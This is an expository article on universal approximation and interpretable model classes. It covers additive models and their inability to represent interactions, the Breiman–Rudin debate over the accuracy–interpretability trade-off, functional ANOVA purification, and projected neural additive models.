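# Universal Approximation and Restricted Hypothesis Classes in Interpretable Machine Learning

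## What universal approximation and readable models are

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns inputs, such as a person's age and income, into an output, such as the chance that the person repays a loan. A learning method picks this function from a *hypothesis class*, a set of functions that its designer fixes in advance. A class is a *universal approximator* if it contains a close match for every continuous function. Neural networks are the best-known example. Designers restrict other classes, in form or size, so that a person can see how the chosen model produces its output from the inputs. Most of the literature calls such a model "inherently interpretable"; *readable* is a shorter term.

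Restricting the hypothesis class may exclude the function that best describes the data. Researchers have disagreed for at least 25 years about how much this reduces accuracy in practice.

### Approximation within a tolerance

A function is continuous if small enough changes in the input produce only small changes in the output. Approximation theorems usually concern continuous functions on a closed and bounded region $K$, meaning one that has finite extent and includes its own edge, such as all ages from 0 to 120. A model $f$ approximates a target $g$ within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if $|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of $K$. A model that is accurate on average but has an error larger than $\varepsilon$ at even one point does not meet this condition. A class of models is universal if it contains such an $f$ for every continuous $g$ on $K$ and every $\varepsilon>0$.

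Polynomials are the classical example. Weierstrass's theorem shows that the class of all polynomials is universal. This requires that the degree can grow without limit, so the class of polynomials of degree five or less, for example, is not universal.

The neural network in the standard theorem has one hidden layer of $k$ units and computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x-\theta_j).$$

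Each unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, subtracts a threshold $\theta_j$, and applies a fixed one-variable function $\sigma$, called the activation function. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that these networks are universal on the unit cube for any continuous $\sigma$ that tends to 0 at $-\infty$ and to 1 at $+\infty$. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same for any nondecreasing $\sigma$ with these limits, even if it is discontinuous.

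Neither result settled exactly which activations work. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed that, under mild regularity conditions, every activation works except a polynomial. Polynomials fail because if $\sigma$ has degree $m$, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most $m$, and so does any sum of units, however many there are. The thresholds also matter, because without them a network of sine units can only produce functions with $f(-x)=-f(x)$, so it can't get close to a cosine.

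### Why the theorem holds

For one input, we can sketch the argument with an S-shaped activation $\sigma$. As $c$ grows, $\sigma(c(x-a))$ approaches a step, close to 0 to the left of $a$ and close to 1 to the right. Subtracting a step at $b$ from a step at $a$ gives a bump that is close to 1 between $a$ and $b$ and close to 0 elsewhere. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into short pieces and put a bump on each, with its height set to the value of $g$ at the left end of the piece, the bumps add up to a staircase that follows $g$.

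Du and Wan (2022), in *CSE 543*, a set of university lecture notes, turn this picture into a count. Suppose $g$ never rises or falls faster than $\rho$ per unit of $x$. On a piece of width $\varepsilon/\rho$, $g$ then stays within $\varepsilon$ of its value at the left end. Neighbouring bumps share an edge, so each piece needs only one step, of height $g(x_i)-g(x_{i-1})$ at the point $x_i=i\varepsilon/\rho$. That makes $\rho/\varepsilon$ units, rounded up. For $g(x)=x^2$, whose slope never exceeds 2, a tolerance of 0.1 takes 20 units and a tolerance of 0.01 takes 200. (Smooth activations blur the edges of the steps, but no step is higher than $\varepsilon$, so the blur costs little.)

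The argument needs an extra step when there are several inputs. Leshno and colleagues first approximate $g$ by a sum of ridge functions, each a one-variable function applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. They then use units of the network to approximate each ridge function separately. They remark that the first step seems to be the harder one.

Cybenko's proof works by contradiction. Suppose the networks could not get close to some continuous function. Then, by a result from functional analysis, we could assign positive and negative weight to the points of the cube, not zero everywhere, so that every possible hidden unit averages to zero. Making the units steeper turns them into half-spaces in the limit, so every half-space would have total weight zero. Only the all-zero weighting has that property, which is a contradiction. A suitable network therefore exists, but the proof doesn't construct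 it or show how big it is.

### What the theorem leaves out

The first gap is size, since Cybenko put no limit on the number of units or on their weights. He suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". With ten inputs and only twenty pieces per input, for example, the staircase has $20^{10}$ cells, about ten trillion.

Then there is training. The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, and a training algorithm may still stop at bad ones.

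Data are a further problem, because the theorem concerns a target $g$ with a definite value at every point, while a learning method has only a finite list of examples, often noisy. Hornik and colleagues also proved that for any $n$ distinct inputs and any $n$ outputs, even random ones, some network with $n$ hidden units reproduces all the outputs exactly. A perfect fit to the examples is therefore no evidence that the network is close to $g$.

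Hornik and colleagues concluded that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few units, or a target that is partly random. Those are the ordinary ways for a model to fail, so their conclusion, though correct, offers limited reassurance. In *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky (2021) counts approximation as one of three parts of a network's test error.

### Four readable forms

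One task can illustrate all four: predicting whether someone released from jail will be arrested again within two years.

A **linear model** multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. An invented example is score = 1 + 0.5 × (prior offences) − 0.04 × (age). Each additional prior offence raises the score by 0.5 for everyone, the same amount that 12.5 more years of age lowers it. Logistic regression uses a fixed S-shaped curve to turn such a score into a probability, and people can read its weights in much the same way.

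An **additive model** (often "GAM", for generalized additive model) replaces each weight with a curve, called the shape function of that input. The age curve might drop steeply from 18 to 30 and then run flat. To read the model, a person looks at one graph per input and adds up the heights at the relevant values. The effect of age can't depend on the number of prior offences, so an additive model can't reproduce even the product of two inputs.

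A **decision tree** is a branching series of yes–no questions. The first question might be whether a person has more than three prior offences. If yes, the tree predicts arrest. If no, the next question is whether the person is under 21, and the tree predicts arrest if yes and no arrest otherwise. The reader follows a single path from the top to an endpoint, or leaf. Because the second question can depend on the first answer, a tree can express interactions between inputs. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls showing a large tree to a room of Colorado judges as part of a study of delays in criminal cases. One branch identified District N as slow. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had already known this about District N.

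A **rule list** is a tree with one long branch. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else, such as a man of 40 with two prior offences.

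### "Interpretable" has no agreed definition

These examples are easy cases, but nobody has a general test for whether a model is readable. Rudin argues that an all-purpose test is impossible because what counts as readable depends on the field where the model is used. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define interpretability as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings. They distinguish it from explainability, the ability to connect those workings to existing scientific knowledge. They acknowledge that whether these are good definitions remains an open question.

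Studies that need a number use proxies instead: few terms, few rules or leaves, shallow depth, no interactions. Rudin builds such a proxy into the learning problem itself, by minimizing

$$\text{fraction of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{size of the model}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$ and size measured in leaves, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin supports small models by citing the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two. That finding concerns memory and doesn't establish that people will understand a seven-term model.

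The proxies can also conflict. In a comment printed with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac described a model nicknamed the Fat Scorecard. It was purely additive, with no interactions, and had 27 characteristics and 162 weights. Its form is readable, but it has far too many weights to read easily. Hoadley called some of the company's larger models, with up to 100 characteristics, very interpretable. By contrast, Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, has in mind models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

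A person can easily read a small model and still learn little about the world from it, because other models may fit the data almost as well. Breiman points out that 30 variables allow about 140,000 different five-variable linear models, and that many of these typically come within one percent of the lowest error, though each implies a different set of important variables.

### The dispute between Breiman and Rudin

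Breiman thought readable models gave up a lot of accuracy, writing that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." His main evidence was a comparison between single trees, grown with CART, a method he helped invent, and random forests, which grow many randomized trees and take a majority vote. Forests had lower error on all ten datasets. The error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on letter recognition, from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, and only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction.

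Breiman still thought understanding was possible. He saw accurate information as the goal, and thought the way to get it was to build the most accurate model first and study it afterwards. In data on 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables, logistic regression had an error of 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%. Breiman scrambled one variable at a time to see how much worse the forest became, and two variables stood out that the logistic regression's weights had not revealed. A very readable model could then use what the forest had helped him find. A logistic regression on just one of those two variables had an error of 15.7%, which beat the full 19-variable regression and closed a third of the gap to the forest.

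Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as ages, counts and test results, as opposed to raw pixels. On such data, Rudin holds, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models after preprocessing. In a project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then repairing the data brought much larger gains. Rudin also reports that the Florida rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use and that takes more than 130 factors. But human experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm, so matching it does not show that the rule list matches the best complex model.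 Rudin does cite other work in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

Rudin's 2025 reply to Breiman tries to explain how he could have seen a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Part of the answer is that the models he counted as simple were linear models and CART trees. A linear model has to treat the effect of age as a straight line, which Rudin considers wrong for every criminal-justice and healthcare model she knows. CART picks its splits by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best small tree, a search that 1984 computers could hardly have done. Breiman's comparison therefore can't separate the accuracy lost by using a single tree from the accuracy lost by growing it badly.

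The rest of the answer is noise in the data. Rudin argues that when the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, a more complex model can do little to improve predictions. Rudin agrees that enormously complex networks dominate in vision and language, where the input almost completely determines the right answer. Breiman's results fit this argument fairly well. His smallest proportional improvement is on diabetes, where even the forest is wrong about a quarter of the time, and one of the largest is on letters. A dataset on types of glass fits badly because it has high error rates but a wide gap (30.4% against 22.0% for the forest), though it has only 214 cases.

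"Generally" and "not necessarily" are compatible if read literally. The disagreement is over how often a readable model is as accurate as a less readable one, which no approximation theorem can settle. Hoadley reported that the Fat Scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair, Isaac's experience was an exception, while Rudin says it is the norm for noisy data.

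### A universal class and a readable member

The class of all decision trees is universal because a tree can cut the region into boxes so small that the target barely varies inside any of them, and give each box its own leaf. Breiman cites a related proof that CART's error converges to the lowest achievable if the trees grow along with the sample. But a person reads a single tree with a fixed number of leaves, and that tree is not universal, so decision trees don't resolve the dispute. A tree with ten leaves has at most ten different outputs, so on $x^2$ between 0 and 1 it can't get closer than 0.05 everywhere. A tolerance of 0.01 takes 50 leaves, even for this simple curve with one input.

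A model with few parts can still be unreadable. Leshno and colleagues describe a continuous activation function so intricate that a single hidden unit, suitably stretched, shifted and scaled, can approximate any continuous function of one variable on any interval. The resulting class is universal and each model in it has only one hidden unit, but nobody could read these models because all the complexity is in the activation function. A restricted form can be both flexible and readable only if its parts are simple enough to understand and the number of parts needed for a given target and tolerance is small enough for a person to follow.

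## What additive models cannot represent

The class of additive models is not universal, even when the curves can be chosen freely, because no sum of these curves closely approximates the product of two inputs.

### The product of two inputs

If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are differentiable, differentiating the additive model $f(x_1,x_2)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$ with respect to $x_1$ leaves $f_1'(x_1)$, and differentiating that with respect to $x_2$ gives 0. For the product $x_1x_2$, the same two steps give 1, so no such model equals the product on any region of the plane, however small. *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators* (Phan, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) uses this zero mixed derivative to explain why additive networks lack universality.

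The argument only rules out equality. Two functions can lie very close together and still have quite different derivatives, so we need something else to show that an additive model can't even get near the product. A difference over the four corners of the square $[-1,1]^2$ does the job:

$$D(f)=f(1,1)-f(1,-1)-f(-1,1)+f(-1,-1).$$

Let $D(f)=f(1,1)-f(1,-1)-f(-1,1)+f(-1,-1)$. If $f(x_1,x_2)=f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)$, each of the values $f_1(1)$, $f_1(-1)$, $f_2(1)$ and $f_2(-1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so $D(f)=0$. For the product $x_1x_2$, each corner contributes 1, so the total is 4. If an additive model is within $\varepsilon$ of the product at all four corners, the two totals differ by at most $4\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1. The constant 0 has a worst-case error of 1 on the square $[-1,1]^2$, since $|x_1x_2|$ never exceeds 1 there, so no additive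 model has a smaller worst-case error than a model that ignores both inputs.

On a rectangle with sides $a$ and $b$, the same reasoning gives a worst error of at least $ab/4$. For $[0,1]^2$ that is 1/4, and the additive function $x_1/2+x_2/2-1/4$ attains it.

In 1951, Diliberto and Straus found a formula for the smallest worst-case error an additive function can have when approximating any continuous target function of two inputs. The formula uses closed bolts, which are closed paths of alternating horizontal and vertical steps. The simplest consists of the four corners of a rectangle. For each path, one averages the target's values at the turning points with alternating signs. The smallest worst-case error is the largest absolute value of these averages over all paths. *Notes on ridge functions and neural networks* (2020) points out that the formula is hard to evaluate in practice because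 there are so many paths.

### The cost depends on the data

Learning methods usually minimise average error, so the relevant loss depends on how the inputs are distributed. A large error in a corner of the input space matters little if few cases lie there.

Suppose the target is $x_1x_2$, the two inputs are independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$, and we want the additive model with the smallest average squared error. Apart from a constant, its curve for $x_1$ is the average of the target at each fixed value of $x_1$. This average is $x_1$ times the mean of $x_2$, which is 0, so the curve is flat. The curve for $x_2$ is flat for the same reason. The best additive fit is therefore the constant 0, which explains none of the variance of $x_1x_2$.

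When both inputs range over $[0,1]$ instead, an additive model captures most of the product's variance. The product's average at a fixed $x_1$ is now $x_1/2$, and the best additive fit is $x_1/2+x_2/2-1/4$. The remainder is $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$. The product has variance $1/9-1/16=7/144$ and the remainder has variance $(1/12)^2=1/144$, so the additive model explains 6/7 of the variance, about 86%.

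On $[1,2]$ the share of the variance that the additive fit captures rises to 54/55. In general, if the inputs are independent and both have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the fit misses a share $\sigma^2/(2\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ of the variance. It misses all of the variance when $\mu = 0$ and little of it when $\sigma$ is small relative to $|\mu|$.

An additive model's error also depends on how the inputs are related. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every case in the data, then $x_1x_2=x_1^2$, which a single curve reproduces exactly. The bound at the corners of the square still holds, but no case in the data lies near the two corners where the inputs have opposite signs, so the test error does not measure how the model would perform there. Because the accuracy lost by using an additive model varies so much with the data, it is unsurprising that Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison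 of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, found that neither type of model consistently performed better across 430 datasets.

### Changing the scale of the output

Many additive models pass the output through a link function $g$, so that the curves add up to $g$ of the expected output:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_N(x_N).$$

With strictly positive inputs and $g=\log$, an additive model can fit the product exactly, because $\log(x_1x_2)=\log x_1+\log x_2$. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) blended the two scales, using $y=(1-\lambda)\log(x_1x_2)+\lambda x_1x_2$ with inputs between 0 and 1. Their method found no interaction at $\lambda=0$ and the same pattern of interaction at every other value, which strengthened as $\lambda$ approached 1. Whether two inputs interact therefore depends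 partly on the scale used to measure the output.

A link function helps only partly, because the same link applies to the whole sum. The logarithm makes $x_1x_2$ additive but not $x_1x_2+x_3$. For $x_1x_2$ on $[-1,1]^2$, no increasing link reduces the worst-case error below 1. An error below 1 would require positive predictions at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and negative predictions at the other two corners. After an increasing link is applied, the values at the first two corners would still have a larger sum than those at the other two, but additivity forces the two sums to be equal.

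### A ladder of classes

The leftover $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ is one piece of a general decomposition, the functional ANOVA (for "analysis of variance"). It splits a function of $N$ inputs into a constant, a main effect for each input, a term for each pair, and so on up to one term that involves all inputs:

$$f(x)=f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+f_{1\dots N}(x).$$

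If the inputs are independent, averages give every term. The constant is the overall mean. The main effect of $x_i$ is the average of $f$ at that value of $x_i$, minus the mean. A pair term is

$$f_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_i,x_j]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_i]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_j]+\mathbb{E}[f],$$

which has the same pattern of signs as the corner difference. Higher terms continue the alternation. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$. For the product on $[0,1]^2$, the sum is $3/144+3/144+1/144=7/144$.

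*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) traces the decomposition to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work. Ilya Sobol' later used the variance shares, here 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, to measure how much each input or group of inputs matters.

Cutting off the sum at order $k$ gives a class of models. Order 1 is the additive model, order 2 adds functions of pairs, and order $N$ contains every function. The number of possible terms grows quickly, as the counts for 20 inputs show:

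| Order | Terms of this order | Terms up to this order |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 190 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1,351 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 6,196 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 21,700 |
| 6 | 38,760 | 60,460 |
| 7 | 77,520 | 137,980 |
| 8 | 125,970 | 263,950 |
| 9 | 167,960 | 431,910 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 616,666 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

After order 10 the counts fall symmetrically. Each function counted here needs its own coefficients. If a main effect takes ten coefficients, a pair takes 100 and a triple takes 1,000, so the 20 main effects need 200 coefficients, the 190 pairs need 19,000, and the 1,140 triples need 1.14 million.

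No interaction order below $N$ is universal. For example, a model limited to pairs can't represent $x_1x_2x_3$ on $[-1,1]^3$. Suppose we add a function's values at the eight corners, each multiplied by the sign of $x_1x_2x_3$ there. The total is 8 for the product itself. It is 0 for any function of only two inputs, because the function takes the same value at two corners that differ only in the remaining input, and those corners have opposite signs. A pairwise model is a sum of such functions, so its total is also 0, and its worst error is again at least 1. The constant 0 attains this bound.

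The average error can again be small. If the three inputs are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, an additive model explains 27/37 of the variance of their product, and a model that also includes pairwise interactions explains 36/37. With ten such inputs, the shares fall to about 20% and 50%.

Even without higher-order terms, an approximation can reproduce most of the variance in the predictions of models that people actually fit. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks and boosted trees (sums of many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones) on six standard datasets, then approximated the models' predictions using only terms of order 1 or 2. These terms reproduced between 85% and 99% of the variance in the predictions. On the superconductivity data, which has 81 inputs, main effects alone reproduced 86%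 for the trees and 89% for the network.

Some of the missing variance comes from the estimation method rather than from interactions. When Ferrere's team also applied the method to a purely additive model of California house prices, it recovered only 94% of the variance. On the other hand, the figures describe the fitted models, so they would not include an interaction that a network failed to learn.

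### The rungs in use

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) build order-1 models from neural networks. They give each input its own small network, which computes that input's shape function, and train all the networks together. By the universal approximation theorem, each network can approximate any continuous curve, so the class can approximate any continuous additive function, but not functions that aren't additive. After training, they subtract each curve's average over the training data and add it to a single constant. The plotted curves then describe exactly how the model computes its score.

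Even in one dimension, a network can fail to learn a curve that it can represent. Agarwal and colleagues made a test set with 100 evenly spaced inputs and a random probability at each. A network with 1,024 standard units, trained as usual on small batches, fit a fairly smooth curve to this jagged target. The team therefore introduced units that compute $\sigma(e^{w}(x-b))$, where a modest weight $w$ produces a very steep slope. These units make sharp jumps easier to learn without expanding what a network can represent.

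On the California housing data, the learned curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. An order-1 model therefore gives a rural town due north of San Francisco the same longitude premium as the city. Only the latitude curve can offset this premium, but it applies equally to every other place at that latitude, so modeling location requires a single term that depends on both coordinates.

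In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) add terms for pairs of inputs to additive models. The resulting models, called GA²Ms, have a curve for each input and a function of two inputs for each selected pair. The researchers argue that these models remain readable because a heat map can display each pair term completely.

Selecting the pairs is the hard part. Lou and colleagues first fit the best additive model. For each pair of inputs, they then split both ranges in two, trying every position for the cuts, and predict the model's average error in each of the four resulting quadrants. They then add to the model the pairs that most reduce the squared error. In a test on an artificial function with eleven interacting pairs, the method ranked ten of them at the top in about ten seconds, while a more accurate method took almost a week. Correlated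 inputs can produce false pairs, because if $x_3$ closely follows $x_2$, an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ also looks like one between $x_1$ and $x_3$.

The argument from heat maps applies to each term separately, and it weakens as the number of terms grows. Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 pairs per model in their experiments, which is too many heat maps for a reader to study. They rank the terms by the size of their contribution, so a reader can start with the largest, but would still see only part of the model.

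The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a fast implementation of the same form. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced Microsoft's software package of that name, describes how the EBM builds the curves from small trees. Training goes through the inputs one at a time, making a very small correction for each, so their order hardly matters. Each finished term is a lookup table.

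By default, the package now selects three times as many pairs as inputs for classification and five times as many for regression. With 20 inputs, that means 60 or 100 heat maps. The package's guide, InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*, says that 25 to 50 times the number of inputs seems to give the best performance in regression, but that so many pairs would usually be too many to interpret. With 20 inputs, even 25 times would be 500 pairs, and only 190 exist.

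Neural versions can also run out of memory. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) found that networks with a term for every pair of inputs did so beyond about 100 inputs, or 4,950 pairs, on a processor with 80 gigabytes. Their alternative fixes the number of terms in advance, for instance at 50 curves and 50 pairs, and learns during training which inputs each term uses.

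An EBM can also include selected terms of three, four or more inputs, as InterpretML's *EBM Internals* documents. With 20 inputs, a model with a few triples can therefore contain $x_1x_2x_3$ without the other 1,139 possible triples. But a two-dimensional heat map cannot show a whole term of this kind, and Kishimoto and colleagues accept that terms with three or more inputs compromise interpretability. Phan and colleagues instead apply the curves to projections of the inputs, which can recover products without any interaction terms.

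### Dividing a function between main effects and interactions

Once a model contains pair terms, its main-effect curves are no longer unique. We can add any function of $x_1$ to the main effect of $x_1$ and subtract it from a pair term that includes $x_1$ without changing any prediction.

Consider a re-arrest score that depends on two yes–no inputs: whether a person is under 21 and whether they have more than three prior offences. The score is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. This model can be written in two ways that give every person the same score. The first has no main effects and an interaction of 1 when both answers are yes, so a reader would conclude that neither youth nor prior offences matter separately. The second gives each yes a main effect of 1 and subtracts 1 whenever at least one answer is yes, so both inputs seem to have strong effects that partly cancel.

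Lengerich and colleagues show the same problem in the common formula $a+bx_1+cx_2+dx_1x_2$. For $a=0$ and $b=c=d=1$, it equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1$, which seems to be a pure interaction.

Their remedy is to count as interaction only what main effects can't explain, which is the convention of the functional ANOVA. For pair terms in the form of tables, such as those in an EBM, they compute it by a procedure called purification:

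1. Take the average of each row of the table, subtract it from the row, and add it to the main effect of the row's input.
2. Do the same with the columns and the other input.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero, then move the averages of the main effects into the constant.

If the model has higher-order terms, the procedure starts with those and works down. For the re-arrest score, with all four combinations equally common, it gives a constant of 1/4, a main effect of +1/4 or −1/4 for each input, and an interaction of +1/4 when the two inputs agree and −1/4 when they differ. A score that is 1 when *either* condition holds differs only in the constant and the sign of the interaction, so "and" and "or" involve the same kind of interaction.

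The averages in these steps are weighted by how common each combination of inputs is. When the weights are equal, one pass is enough. Lengerich and colleagues prove that otherwise the amount left to move at least halves with each pass.

The effect on real models can be large. In boosted trees with pair terms trained on the California housing data, the raw interaction of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean. Purification corrected this without changing the models' predictions. Lou's models need less correction because they fit the main effects first and the pairs only to the remaining errors. Even so, in a GA²M that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, an input with many pair terms.

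When inputs are correlated, the simple formula with averages no longer isolates the interactions. The usual replacement requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a proper subset of its inputs. Ferrere and colleagues show that this decomposition is unique if the inputs fill a box and their joint density lies between two positive constants. They also construct explicit basis functions for it, which are products of polynomials divided by the density of the inputs involved. For categorical inputs, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) gives an exact formula. Uniqueness fails if two inputs are always equal, because $x_1x_2$, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ are then equal on the data.

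Even a unique decomposition depends on the population as well as the model. In the re-arrest example, if the number of prior offences is independent of age, being under 21 raises the average score by 0.5 when half of people have more than three prior offences and by 0.1 when a tenth do, even though the model is the same. Lengerich and colleagues found that the strength of the main effects in models of re-arrest in Florida varied considerably with the distribution they used for purification. They consider the true distribution of the data the right one to use, but it is seldom known.

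## Readable architectures that can approximate any function

An additive model becomes a universal approximator if its curves can act on weighted sums of the inputs as well as on single inputs. Stacking further layers of curves has the same effect, and so does letting the coefficient of each input depend on the other inputs. Each design keeps something a person can look at, such as a curve or a coefficient, but makes some other part of the model harder to read.

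### Curves of weighted sums

Phan and colleagues analyse the projected neural additive model (PNAM), which computes

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i(z_i),\qquad z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}T_{ij}x_j.$$

The model forms $M$ projections $z_i$ of the $N$ inputs, passes each through its own small network $g_i$, and adds the results. Training adjusts the matrix $T$ of projection weights together with the networks $g_i$. If $T$ is the identity matrix, each projection is a single input and the model is an ordinary neural additive model.

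The product of two inputs now takes only two curves, both parabolas:

$$x_1x_2=\left(x_1+\tfrac14x_2\right)^2-\left(x_1-\tfrac14x_2\right)^2.$$

For $x_1=2$ and $x_2=4$, this gives $9-1=8$. The product of three inputs, which defeats any model limited to pairs, takes four cubic curves:

$$24\,x_1x_2x_3=(x_1+x_2+x_3)^3-(x_1+x_2-x_3)^3-(x_1-x_2+x_3)^3-(-x_1+x_2+x_3)^3.$$

The proof that PNAMs are universal generalises these identities. For a continuous target and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it goes as follows:

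1. Polynomials in several inputs are universal, so some polynomial is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the target.
2. Every polynomial is exactly a sum of one-variable polynomials of projections.
3. If there are $M$ of these one-variable polynomials, small networks can approximate each of them within $\varepsilon/(2M)$, which adds at most another $\varepsilon/2$.

Most of the work is in step 2. To produce a term $x_1^px_2^q$, Phan and colleagues look for weights $\zeta_i$ with

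$$\sum_i\zeta_i\,(x_1+c_ix_2)^{p+q}=x_1^px_2^q.$$

Expanding the left side gives one linear equation for each of the $p+q+1$ combinations of powers. These equations always have a solution if the $p+q+1$ numbers $c_i$ are all different. Sometimes fewer projections are enough. For example, $x_1^2x_2$ equals $\tfrac16\left[(x_1+x_2)^3-(x_1-x_2)^3-2x_2^3\right]$, which uses three projections instead of four.

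To add a third input, we group the polynomial by powers of $x_3$. The coefficients are polynomials in $x_1$ and $x_2$, so we can already write them as sums of polynomials in projections $z$. This leaves a sum of polynomials in two variables, $z$ and $x_3$, which the two-variable argument turns into curves of $z+cx_3$. Each $z+cx_3$ is again a weighted sum of the inputs, so we can repeat this step for any number of inputs, though the number of projections may become very large. As with the classical theorems, the proof does not guarantee that training will find good projections.

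### What was already known

The form is much older than its neural version. In 1981, Friedman and Stuetzle introduced projection pursuit regression, which fits a sum of curves of projections to data, adding one projection at a time. In 1984, Diaconis and Shahshahani characterised the functions that such a sum can equal exactly, and studied how far the choice of projections is unique. It often isn't. For any nonzero $c$,

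$$x_1x_2=\frac{1}{4c}\left[(x_1+cx_2)^2-(x_1-cx_2)^2\right].$$

A direction is the list of weights $a=(a_1,\dots,a_N)$ in a projection. In 1993, Lin and Pinkus proved that if the curves are unrestricted, the sums are universal exactly when no nonzero homogeneous polynomial (one whose terms all have the same degree) vanishes at every available direction. A plain additive model fails this test because its directions are the coordinate axes, and $a_1a_2$ is zero on all of them. Any other finite list of directions also fails, because we can choose a linear factor that vanishes at each direction and multiply them to get a polynomial that vanishes at all of them. A universal class must therefore allow different directions for different targets, as a PNAM does by learning $T$.

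The universality of PNAMs also follows from the theorems about ordinary networks, since a network with one hidden layer is a PNAM that applies the same activation function to every projection. Phan and colleagues call their work the first theoretical foundation for PNAMs, which is fair for this architecture, but the universality was to be expected. Their construction gives explicit directions for the projections. By their account, Pinkus (1999), a survey of approximation theory for neural networks, obtained the same growth in the number of projections but proved only that good directions exist. Their paper also introduces penalties that keep the projections simple and a procedure for turning the trained curves into formulas.

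### What projections hide

An additive model of re-arrest gives age its own graph, but in a PNAM the horizontal axis of a graph might be "prior offences plus a quarter of age", and age may enter every other graph as well. In the product example with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=4$, the two curves contribute 9 and −1, and neither contribution can be attributed to $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone. Phan and colleagues concede that their models offer global but not local interpretability, meaning that a reader can learn which inputs matter overall but can't see directly what one input contributed to one prediction.

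Phan and colleagues rank the inputs' overall importance by the average absolute value of each input's weights in $T$. On its own, this ranking can be arbitrary. In the formula with $c$ above, the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ have absolute values 1 and $c$. With $c=0.1$, $x_1$ looks ten times as important as $x_2$, and with $c=10$ it looks a tenth as important, although the predictions are the same and treat the inputs alike. Phan and colleagues therefore penalise curves with large outputs. If the inputs in this example are independent and have the same distribution, symmetric around zero, the penalty favours $c=1$, where the inputs tie, because the curves' mean squared output is smallest there. They warn that the ranking may be wrong if this penalty is absent or badly calibrated.

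Another penalty pulls the whole model back towards a plain additive one. It uses the singular value decomposition $T=Q_1\Sigma Q_2^{\mathsf T}$, which splits $T$ into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a further rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The penalty is

$$\sqrt{2(M-\operatorname{tr}Q_1)}+\sqrt{2(N-\operatorname{tr}Q_2)},$$

which is zero when neither rotation does anything, so that each curve receives at most one input. Training then mixes inputs only where mixing lowers the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Further penalties push single weights, and whole curves, to zero. On data about mathematical knots, the penalties made the ranking more stable without turning the model into a plain additive one.

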